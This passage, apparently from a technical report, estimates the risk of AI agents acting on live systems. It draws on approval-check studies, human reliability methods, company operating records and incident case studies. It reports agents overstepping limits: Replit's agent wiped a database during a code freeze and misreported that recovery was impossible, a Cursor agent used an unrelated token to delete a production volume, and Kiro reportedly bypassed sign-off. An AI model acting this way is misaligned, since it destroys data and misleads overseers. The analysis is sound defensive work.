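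A company's miss rate therefore depends on its mix of cases. Suppose a check misses 11% of obvious dangers and 81% of ambiguous ones, and 30% of unsafe proposals are ambiguous. The overall miss rate is 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 32%. Ambiguous cases make up about three-quarters of the unsafe proposals that reach the approver, which is one reason to expect the approver to do worse on these proposals than on a random sample of unsafe ones.

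### Judging a command by its effects

A command's text may not reveal what it will do. A command to clear temporary files can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, if the script it calls is different. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, each paired with a harmless version that has the same request and command.

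Their system, Caper, runs the command in an isolated container and gives a language-model approver a summary of what changed. If the approver objects, Caper restores the container. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Without the summary, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the twins. When Caper replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the approver in both versions, so the 62.7% does not describe Anthropic's own classifier.

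Caper would help less with the quarterly volume. A trial deletion would show that the volume disappears, which the approver already knows, but not that a job will need it in two months. Caper can also undo only changes inside its container, so it could not restore the volume if the deletion request reached the cloud provider.

### What approvers see and what they miss

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the design of an approval request affects the decision. The study divided 80 volunteers among four displays, and each volunteer judged six safe and six unsafe proposals.

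| What the approver saw | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

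Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the danger depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with either display.

Even with the short description, the volunteers made far fewer mistakes than Anthropic's testers. One possible reason is that half the proposals were unsafe, so the volunteers had reason to expect unsafe ones. By contrast, one in 246 of the proposals the storage approver sees is unsafe.

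People also tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses, so an approver's confidence is poor evidence of a safe decision.

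A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Experienced Python programmers did better than beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Sending approvers fewer requests might reduce fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional request, down to a minimum of 20%. When this reviewer saw all 125 actions in a simulation, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Anthropic's testers also got worse over a session, but they were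 far from perfect at the start.

Receiving fewer approval requests did not help people block overreach in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Those who wrote standing rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among those who were asked about every action. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause much fatigue, and the groups differed in other ways, but the result suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough.

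None of these participants was an on-call engineer protecting a real system. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks.

### Models' judgement of their own actions

An agent could also check its own proposals. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, using 328 risky situations in simulated tools. When asked whether an action was risky, based on a general description of the situation, the models said yes more than 98% of the time. They recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases when they read the full record of the same action. When they had to act in the same situation, they behaved safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

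The first two results are a poor measure of judgement, because every case was risky and a model that always answered yes would score 100%. The third probably understates how safely agents normally act, since the researchers chose situations in which agents had already gone wrong. The models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are also old. Still, the gap shows that a correct answer about a danger is weak evidence that an agent will avoid it.

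Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model review each proposed action, using a general description of the situation. The average share of safe runs rose from 14% to 69%, compared with 45% when they only added safety instructions to the agent's prompt. The second copy is useful as a check, although it may miss the same risks as the agent. The agent's own statement that a volume is unused deserves no separate credit in the event tree.

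### Predicting risk during a run

A run can become dangerous through a series of steps that each look harmless. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small neural network trained to follow a run and predict the state that each proposed action would lead to. It calculates two scores from that prediction, one for immediate danger and one for risk built up over earlier steps. It stops the run if the immediate score or a combination of the two is too high. Each decision takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with several seconds for some checks that use a large language model.

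On the benchmark that supplied its training data, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and stopped 3.7% of safe ones. On average, it intervened 3.6 steps before the first dangerous action. The published rates for this benchmark are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a very small test set. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, it caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and stopped 10% to 29% of safe ones. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds to limit false alarms on safe runs, but that limit does not hold for a different kind of work.

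False alarms matter because unsafe proposals are rare. If DreamGuard caught 77% of the storage agent's 200 unsafe proposals and stopped 10% of the 9,800 safe ones, it would raise 154 correct alarms and 980 false ones a year. About six in seven alarms would be false, and an approver who had to review them all might start to dismiss them.

A check that never fails in a simulator can still have a substantial failure rate. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* describes a layered gate that let through no malicious instructions in simulated incidents, compared with 64% for an unguarded agent. The experiment had 2,250 runs across nine configurations. If each had 250, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.2% on the gate's failure rate. The gate also roughly doubled the number of steps needed to contain an incident, from 2.4 to 4.7.

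### Human reliability analysis

Nuclear engineers faced a similar lack of data on operators' mistakes and developed *human reliability analysis*, which estimates the probability of human error in a task. In the *Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction* (THERP), published in full by Swain and Guttmann in 1983, the analyst divides a task into steps, looks up a nominal error probability for each, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress and experience. Heavy workload, for example, doubles the error rate of experienced staff following a procedure step by step.

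In THERP's tables, people who check someone else's routine work miss an error about 10% of the time with a written procedure and 20% without one. Both figures are far below the 86% miss rate for Anthropic's testers, so an analyst who took an approver's miss rate from THERP could badly underestimate it.

The *Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique* (HEART), which Williams introduced in the 1980s, is quicker. The analyst picks one of a few general task types, each with a nominal error probability, and then the conditions that make errors more likely:

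error probability = nominal probability × Π [(mᵢ − 1) × aᵢ + 1]

Here mᵢ is the maximum multiplier for condition i, aᵢ is the analyst's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how fully the condition applies, and Π means the factors are multiplied together.

Suppose an on-call engineer has to approve a list of deletions during an outage. HEART gives a nominal error probability of 0.02 for a routine, well-practised task done quickly. The analyst might adjust it as follows.

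| Condition | Maximum multiplier | How fully it applies | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little time to notice and correct errors | 11 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Too much information at once | 6 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.25 | 1.5 |

The result is 0.02 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 0.18. Deletions can wait, so the company could hold the list until the outage is over. Removing the time pressure lowers the estimate to 0.06.

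The method is more useful for such comparisons than for the absolute number. The approver's task also fits another HEART category, a fairly simple task done rapidly or with little attention, which has a nominal error probability of 0.09. The same adjustments then give 0.81 instead of 0.18. HEART's values come from older research and judgement about industrial work, not about people reviewing an agent's proposals.

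THERP also has a rule for dependence between people. If a first approver has an error probability of 0.18 and a second is highly dependent on the first, the second fails with probability (1 + 0.18)/2 = 0.59 if the first has failed. Together they miss 10.6% of unsafe proposals, compared with 3.2% if they were independent. Two engineers who read the same summary from the agent might easily be this dependent.

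### Rates for the storage example

The storage example's estimate of 0.52 permanent losses a year uses a 20% miss rate for the policy check and a 90% approval rate for the proposals it misses. With the rates from Anthropic's comparison, 11% and 95%, the estimate falls to 0.30. With the 81% miss rate from the ambiguous operations tasks and the same 95% approval rate, it rises to 2.2.

The quarterly volume resembles the ambiguous tasks more than the clearly dangerous commands, so the higher figure is the safer starting point. But both rates come from checks on coding agents, and the company should replace them with rates it measures itself. It could build test deletion proposals from volumes that looked idle last year but later came back into use, run them through the policy check, and mix those that pass into the approver's normal list. The software must block these test deletions even if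 the approver accepts them.

One test proposal a week would give 52 results a year. If the approver accepted half of them, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%, which is precise enough for this estimate. The company should also record how many requests the approver had already handled that day, because an average could hide a much higher miss rate at the end of a long list.

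## Operating records from companies that run such agents

Planted proposals show how often a check fails, but not how often the whole system causes harm in ordinary use. Direct evidence of that rate has to come from companies that run agents on live systems and record how often they cause harm. Google and an engineer at Microsoft published accounts of such agents in 2026, but neither account gives both a rate of harmful actions and the number of actions used to calculate it. The most detailed published rates come from Meta and are for code changes.

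### Google's incident agent

Google built its agent AI Operator to respond first to production alerts. The agent runs several investigations in parallel, settles on a probable cause and chooses a repair. An engineer approves critical repairs (autonomy level L2), while the agent carries out minor ones by itself (L3). After a repair, the agent waits for a set time and investigates again if the incident is still going on. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents.

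AI Operator cannot change production directly. It sends each request to a separate gateway, Actus, which does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident and checks for other actions in progress. If the risk score is high or the system is in an unusual state, Actus downgrades an L3 request to L2 and sends it to an engineer for approval. Engineers can also pause every agent action at once.

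An agent gets L3 permission for a type of incident only after a sustained record of success on cases with expert-verified answers, which Google calls gold data. Software labels most other cases, and some of those labels are wrong, so the precision Google observes can differ from the true precision. Experts therefore check a varied sample. For example, suppose automatic labels mark 900 of 1,000 repairs as correct, an observed precision of 90%. If experts find that 95% of the "correct" repairs and 10% of the "wrong" ones were in fact right, the true precision is

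0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%

These numbers are invented, because Google has published neither its observed nor its true precision. Precision also differs from safety, because any repair that doesn't exactly match the expert's answer, including the program and version, counts as wrong even if it is harmless.

The published results measure how quickly engineers mitigate incidents. In a controlled comparison, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis about the cause reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%. Dashboards that gather the evidence for each incident reduced it by about 44% for the incidents they support, though the paper does not describe a control group for that figure. Both tools help people investigate, so neither result measures the risk of letting an agent act.

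Papapanagiotou and colleagues' account is good evidence that a large company trusts this design with minor incidents, but it gives no numbers for the event tree. They describe one incident that AI Operator misdiagnosed and failed to fix, but they don't report how common such failures are or give a rate of harmful or mistaken actions. They also don't say how many of the thousands of incidents ended in an action without approval, or how often Actus sent a request back to an engineer.

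### Zero critical incidents, out of how many?

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a group of agents that repair network equipment at a large cloud provider. After several months of gradual deployment, the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help. They acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, with no visible effect on customers. Malik, who works in Azure networking at Microsoft, also reports zero critical incidents.

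The paper doesn't state how many incidents the agents handled or how many actions they took. By the rule of three, zero critical incidents in 300 actions would support an upper bound of 1% per action, while zero in 30,000 would support 0.01%. Without the number of actions, the claim of zero critical incidents doesn't support any particular bound. The same problem affects the unnecessary repairs. If there were 50 and none affected customers, the chance that such a repair affects customers could still be as high as about 6%.

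Malik does not define a critical incident either. Malik explains the count of zero by saying that the safety framework kept every potentially harmful action from reaching production without appropriate verification. That covers only actions that somebody recognised as potentially harmful, which would not have included the one involving the quarterly volume.

The missing counts probably exist, because the agents gain or lose authority according to their success rate, their rate of unnecessary or incorrect actions, and how often software rolls back their changes or people overrule them. Malik says only that rollbacks occurred in a small percentage of attempts and that all of them succeeded in time. A count of rollbacks would be especially useful because each rollback follows a repair that went wrong and tests a recovery layer.

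### Meta's risk score for code changes

Meta has published much more about the related problem of predicting whether a change to its code will cause an incident. Its Diff Risk Score model is trained on past changes. Specialists at Meta review every serious incident and identify its cause, so the training labels are more reliable than those in most research on software defects, where researchers guess the cause from later fixes.

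Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, compare several versions. The simplest is a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Its inputs include:

- the size of the change and the number of files it touches
- how many people have modified those files
- whether the files or their folders were involved in earlier incidents
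- whether the code belongs to a critical service
- how many changes the author has made before

The best version is a language model with 13 billion parameters. It reads the change, its title and the author's test plan. Meta trained it on code and past changes, then fine-tuned it on changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident.

The researchers trained the models on 855,282 changes from January 2022 to early May 2023, of which 1,981 had caused incidents. They tested them on 181,052 changes from July to October 2023, with 305 incidents. Splitting the data by date prevents a model from learning from changes made after the ones it has to predict, which a random split would allow. They ranked the test changes by risk and counted how many incidents Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest changes. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

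| Share of changes held back | Incidents caught, regression | Incidents caught, language model | Incident rate among the rest, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1 in 760 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1 in 930 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1 in 2,600 |

Without any model, about one change in 590 caused an incident. The score is therefore useful for choosing which changes to examine, but a low score does not show that a change is safe. The language model also beat the existing regression in a second part of Meta. When each held back 10% of changes there, the language model caught 39.4% of 160 incidents and the regression caught 26.3%.

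Meta has used a regression of this kind to replace complete bans on changes during busy periods. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with a list of the most sensitive parts of the code, drawn up by experts. On past data, the experts' list held back 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, while the model caught 60.8% by holding back the same number. In one winter holiday period, Meta held back only 16% of changes. Engineers made 42% more changes than in the previous winter and there were 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per change fell by about two-thirds. Other differences between the two winters may explain part of the improvement.

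Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar model. According to *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), about 5% of its changes have caused incidents, roughly 30 times Meta's rate, which suggests that the two companies count different things as incidents. On past data, the model flagged 78.8% of the changes that had caused incidents, and 92.6% of the changes it flagged had caused one. If 5% of the test changes had caused incidents, so had about one in 90 of the changes the model cleared. At Meta's incident rate, a model with the same error rates would be correct in only about 29% of its flags. Prime Video had not yet tested the model during live events.

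A storage company would have to build its own risk score almost from scratch, because a score for code doesn't measure risk in storage. It could train the score on the age of a volume, its pattern of use and its owner's past labelling mistakes, but it would have few examples. In the original storage example, the agent wrongly deletes about 20 volumes a year, so collecting as many cases as Meta had would take a century. Old usage records would supply more examples, and the company could also use them to test its agent. Meta says its own models for the risk of configuration changes are at an earlier stage than its score for code.

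### Code changes without human review

Meta now uses the score to let some changes skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, RADAR, that applies fixed rules, the risk score, a language-model reviewer and conventional tests. It has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. RADAR's changes were later reversed a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one-fiftieth as often.

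This is the closest published record to an end-to-end rate for automated approval, and it covers a large number of changes. But Adams and colleagues give only the ratio of RADAR's incident rate to that of other changes. If other changes caused incidents at the rate in the 2023 test data, RADAR's rate would be about one in 30,000.

RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, such as removing unused code, so the ratio does not show that it reviews code better than people do. In the 2023 data, the riskier half of changes already had almost eight times as many incidents as the safer half, when both were still reviewed the same way. Adams and colleagues say that their comparison is not causal and that engineers may fix some faults without recording an incident. During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but the paper does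 not give separate incident rates for the two periods.

One of RADAR's rules uses operating records directly. Meta's code-editing agent works from a prepared set of instructions for each type of task. Its changes can skip human review only if the set it used has caused no incidents in 60 days and has produced a minimum number of changes, which the paper does not state. To show with 95% confidence that changes made from one set are safer than the average change in the 2023 data, Meta would need about 1,800 of them without an incident.

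### Change failure rates for AI-assisted work

Many companies track how often their software releases fail. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, defines the *change fail rate* as the share of deployments that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix. Its *deployment rework rate* is the share of deployments that are unplanned and made in response to a production incident. DORA added the second measure in 2024 because the first did not fit well statistically with its other measures (RedMonk, 2025).

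The published figures for AI-assisted work measure several different things:

- DORA's sample calculator raises the change fail rate from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, as InfoQ (2026) reports. This is an assumption, and DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) advises companies to adapt the calculator's assumptions to their own circumstances.
- Incidents per pull request (a proposed code change) more than tripled in data from 22,000 developers, according to Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). The software company Cortex found a rise of only about 23%, as ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws* reports.
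- In a survey of 700 engineers and managers by Harness (2026), 69% of the heaviest users of AI coding tools said that their teams often have deployment problems when AI-generated code is involved. This is a share of people, not of deployments.
- CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests, found a success rate of 70.8% on the main version of its customers' code, according to Thoughtworks. Most of these failures would normally stop a change before it reached users.

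The result depends heavily on the companies and the definition, as the gap between a tripling and a 23% rise shows. A ratio of incidents to pull requests does not link each incident to the change that caused it. Comparing AI-written code with human code is also becoming harder, since AI wrote 52.7% of the code in a sample of more than 500 companies in the second quarter of 2026, according to DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026).

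None of these rates can replace the storage agent's 2%. They describe new code rather than operational commands, and the change fail rate excludes the loss of the quarterly volume because it counts only problems that need immediate attention.

### Staged rollout as a measurement

A company can also measure the risk of one particular change while making it. In a staged rollout, the canary is a sample. If a fault appears in a share f of the units exposed to the change, and appears independently in each, the probability that at least one of n units reveals it is

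1 − (1 − f)^n

For example, if an agent proposes a new setting for 10,000 servers and the setting makes 2% of them crash, applying it everywhere at once would crash about 200 servers. A canary of 50 servers has a 64% chance of revealing the fault. A canary of 149 has a 95% chance, and about three of its servers would crash. Rarer faults need much larger canaries. If the setting crashed only 0.1% of servers, a 95% chance would require a canary of 2,995, almost a third of the fleet.

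The formula holds only if monitoring detects every crash the change causes. If it detects only half of them, the test on 149 servers has a 78% chance of revealing the fault. Unrelated crashes also make the result harder to interpret. If they affect another 1% of servers during the test, the company should expect about 1.5 crashes among the 149 servers if the change has no fault and 4.5 if it does. A single crash is then little evidence of a fault, so the company has to compare the canary with servers that still have the old setting.

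A canary also works only if the change can be applied to a small part of the system first. A new rule for a database that every application shares takes effect everywhere at once. Other faults appear only at scale. For example, draining five groups of machines may overload the rest even if draining one is harmless. In that case f is zero during the canary stage, so the canary can succeed even though the full rollout would fail.

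A company can miss delayed effects because it has to stop watching at some point. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual observation periods to become a bottleneck as AI increases the number of changes, but with shorter periods the company would miss more. For storage, even a week is too short. Suppose the agent deletes 149 volumes as a canary, and 2% of them hold data for quarterly jobs. Only about 1 in 13 of those jobs runs within the next seven days, so f falls from 2% to about 0.15%, and the chance of discovering the mistake falls from 95% to about 20%. The deletion window closes at the end of the same week. The canary would probably look successful even though it had deleted about three volumes that the company needs.

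The company could avoid this by blocking access to the volumes for a full quarter before deleting them. Each quarterly job would then fail while its data still existed, and an engineer could restore access in minutes. This would cost three months of storage fees, and it would still miss a volume that a job uses only once a year.

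## Incident reports and registries

Operating records count many actions but describe few failures in detail. An incident report can trace how one failure got past every barrier, but it leaves out the actions that went well. Four cases between July 2025 and April 2026 are documented well enough to trace this way.

### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with the coding agent from Replit, a development platform. He declared a code freeze and, according to SaaStr, gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still ran a command that wiped a live database with records on 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies.

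Those instructions were the only safeguard against the deletion. Lemkin had not realised that development and production shared one database, and the agent could change it without approval.

The recovery layer worked, but the agent almost kept Lemkin from using it by telling him that it had destroyed every version of the database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) quotes his later post that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack, Replit had already stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reverses database changes. Replit then introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, Fortune (2025) reports. Staff at the storage company should test a restore themselves, because an agent that has wrongly deleted a volume may also be wrong about whether they can get it back.

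### Kiro and the AWS cost tool, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a system behind a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the tool for 13 hours, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions. It says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The employee, quoted in The Stack, called two outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event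 affected AWS is entirely false.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because the outage required both a destructive choice by the agent and a role that allowed it. A fault tree would join them with an AND gate. Determining whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence requires knowing whether agents choose destructive repairs more often than engineers with the same permissions. Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. But it has released no data that would let anyone else check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

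The accounts also differ about human approval. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off required for production changes. Amazon lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards. An analyst needs to know which is right, because preventing agents from bypassing an existing check requires a different fix from adding a missing one.

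### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), who runs the online course platform DataTalks.Club, describes moving another website to AWS with the coding agent Claude Code. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes infrastructure and keeps a *state file* listing what it manages. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev rejected Claude's advice to keep that site separate from the course platform.

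Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, so the human check worked at this point. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates and gave it the files from his old computer for comparison. Without his noticing, the agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then wrote that it would run "terraform destroy", which removes everything listed in the state file. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let the command run.

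The command deleted the course platform, its database and the automated snapshots. AWS support found one more snapshot, which Grigorev could not see in his own account, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He had seen the exact command, but the danger came from the state file. He now reviews Terraform's plan of changes himself and runs every command by hand.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an early account of the database's deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when a credential did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Crane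 had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration.

Crane says he created the token only to manage web domains and that Railway offered no way to restrict it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process did not make the choice obvious. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an API that carried them out immediately without asking for confirmation.

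The two accounts differ most about the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them on the deleted volume and that the newest one he could recover was three months old. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything else. According to Abdelwahab's later account, the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, and PocketOS got all its data back. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API too.

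Those disaster backups may not help after every kind of deletion. In the Railway forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the same recovery. A reply called this a very different scenario because Railway's safeguard covers the deletion of a whole volume.

### Which barriers failed and which held

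| Barrier | Replit | Kiro | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | Failed | None reported | Failed | Failed |
| Limits on access | Absent: shared database | Failed: role too broad | Absent: shared setup | Failed: token too broad |
| Human approval | Absent | Disputed | Worked once, then failed | Absent |
| Delayed deletion | None reported | None reported | None reported | Bypassed |
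| Backups the customer could see | Rollback held | No data loss reported | Failed | Only an old copy usable at first |
| Provider's hidden copy | Not needed | Not needed | Held | Held |

Kaya and colleagues, whose database experiment followed these cases, point out that in the three data deletions, written instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer it could not reach saved the data.

The pattern is a good reason to enforce limits in software and to keep a copy outside the agent's permissions. It can't be used to estimate how often instructions fail, because incident reports leave out the cases where the agent obeyed. The three successful recoveries are also weak evidence of how often recovery works. Even if the cases were a random sample, a recovery layer that failed 63% of the time would succeed in all three about 5% of the time.

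At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the customer also did not know about the copy that saved the data. A LOPA analyst could not count such a copy as a layer of protection, because nobody at the company can confirm that it works. The storage company would need to keep its own copy in an account the agent cannot access, and to test regularly that it can restore from it.

### Amazon's review of March 2026

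In March 2026, Amazon's retail engineers reviewed several outages, one of which kept customers from completing purchases for nearly six hours. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". It also said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the reference to AI-assisted changes was gone from the document by the time of the meeting. Amazon also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the store. NDTV reports a 90-day safety reset covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews for each change.

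Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. It also says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon's own version includes a path that the storage example leaves out, in which a person acts on an agent's bad advice. The person submits the change under their own name, so it bypasses any policy check on the agent's proposals. If the storage agent told an engineer that a volume was unused and the engineer deleted it, the company would probably record the deletion as human error.

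### What the registries count

The Agent Incident Registry, described by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), contains 487 records of events made public from 2022 to 2026. It separates *realized harm*, in which somebody suffered a real consequence, from *demonstrated capability*, in which a researcher showed only that harm was possible. The registry keeps one record per event, however many articles describe it. A second person reviewed every record but could see the first person's labels. Kumar and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for agents.

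Realized harm appears in 38% of all records. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted, the share is 24%, or 40% if the ten largest sources are excluded. These figures mostly reflect how an event became public, and none of them is the probability that an agent causes harm. Of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, 179 involve realized harm, compared with 5 of the 285 from vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations.

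The same mixture can make autonomy look more dangerous than the evidence supports. Among those 336 records, realized harm appears in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. In the full registry, if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure types, the shares would be 42% and 45%. This adjustment is rough because some groups contain only one or two records, but it removes most of the apparent effect.

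Wang and colleagues used two general AI incident databases to study how people and agents fail together. From 3,754 records they selected 695 incidents and sorted them into 12 failure modes, such as an agent exceeding its boundaries or a user having no chance to intervene in time. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, but with more autonomy the user may learn of a mistake only after the agent has finished. An analyst could use the 12 modes as a checklist when building an event tree.

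Their search also shows that such collections are incomplete. In a sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 met the criteria for inclusion. At that rate, it found roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the databases and missed about 230. The databases overlap little. One had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. If the two had collected cases independently, this overlap would imply about 20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53 such public incidents, of which they contain 30. Both draw on the news, so they probably tend to include the same cases, which would make 53 too low. The estimate also excludes incidents that companies never disclosed.

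A registry can also preserve an early version of events. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) states that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data", although AWS restored the database a day later. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page lists the Replit case under a title that ends in "Loss of Production Data". Anyone who estimated severity from these summaries could wrongly count both incidents as permanent data losses.

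### Replaying incidents with a control

*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a November 2026 project, recreates incidents in simulated environments to test whether the cause blamed in a report can produce the harm. The researchers build two versions of each incident that differ only in that cause. In the Replit case, the agent checks its work with tests that use the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Software then inspects the final state of the system, so the result does not depend on the agent's account.

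The researchers first compared 253 incident records with more detailed sources, correcting 76 and finding two that the sources contradicted. They then built 108 replays of 96 incidents. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs when the cause blamed for the incident was present, and in at most 1% when it was absent. In the Replit replay, the models wiped production records in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

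At least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of the 108 replays. The researchers raised this to 96 by adding older or weaker models, allowing more turns or restoring missing details, so the headline figure of 89% is less informative about current models. The harm never recurred in simulated cloud versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. The researchers suspect that the public reports leave out too much of what happened before the harmful command, so this result does not show that the reports are wrong.

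Of 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. A company that tests its agent only against malicious instructions would miss the most common kind of reported harm. In further tests on replays that had often ended in harm, a warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, while repeating a rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67% to 80%. The storage company could attach a warning of the first kind to its list of idle volumes, saying that some belong to quarterly jobs and that deleting them would destroy live data.

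The 18% to 33% are probabilities of harm when a known hazard is present. To get a rate per task, the company would also have to know how often its agent meets such a hazard:

P(harm) = P(hazard present) × P(harm | hazard present)

where harm without the hazard is rare enough to ignore. The replays inform only the second factor, and only for hazards that have already caused a reported incident or closely resemble one.

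### What the reports add to the storage estimate

The PocketOS incident shows a path missing from the storage example. An agent that finds a powerful token can delete a volume without submitting a proposal, which bypasses the policy check, the approver and possibly the deletion window. If the storage agent did this to one live volume a year and the window did not apply, the estimate of 0.52 expected losses would rise by about 0.15, given the 14.5% backup failure rate in the example with shared storage.

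Incident reports also show common causes. Terraform controlled both Grigorev's database and its automated snapshots, so one command removed both.

The cases suggest a level of severity between a quick repair and permanent loss. PocketOS eventually recovered everything, but for more than a day it had only three-month-old data. Customers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane helped the firms rebuild reservations from payment histories and emails. The storage company should give a long recovery its own line in the cost table.

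### The missing denominator

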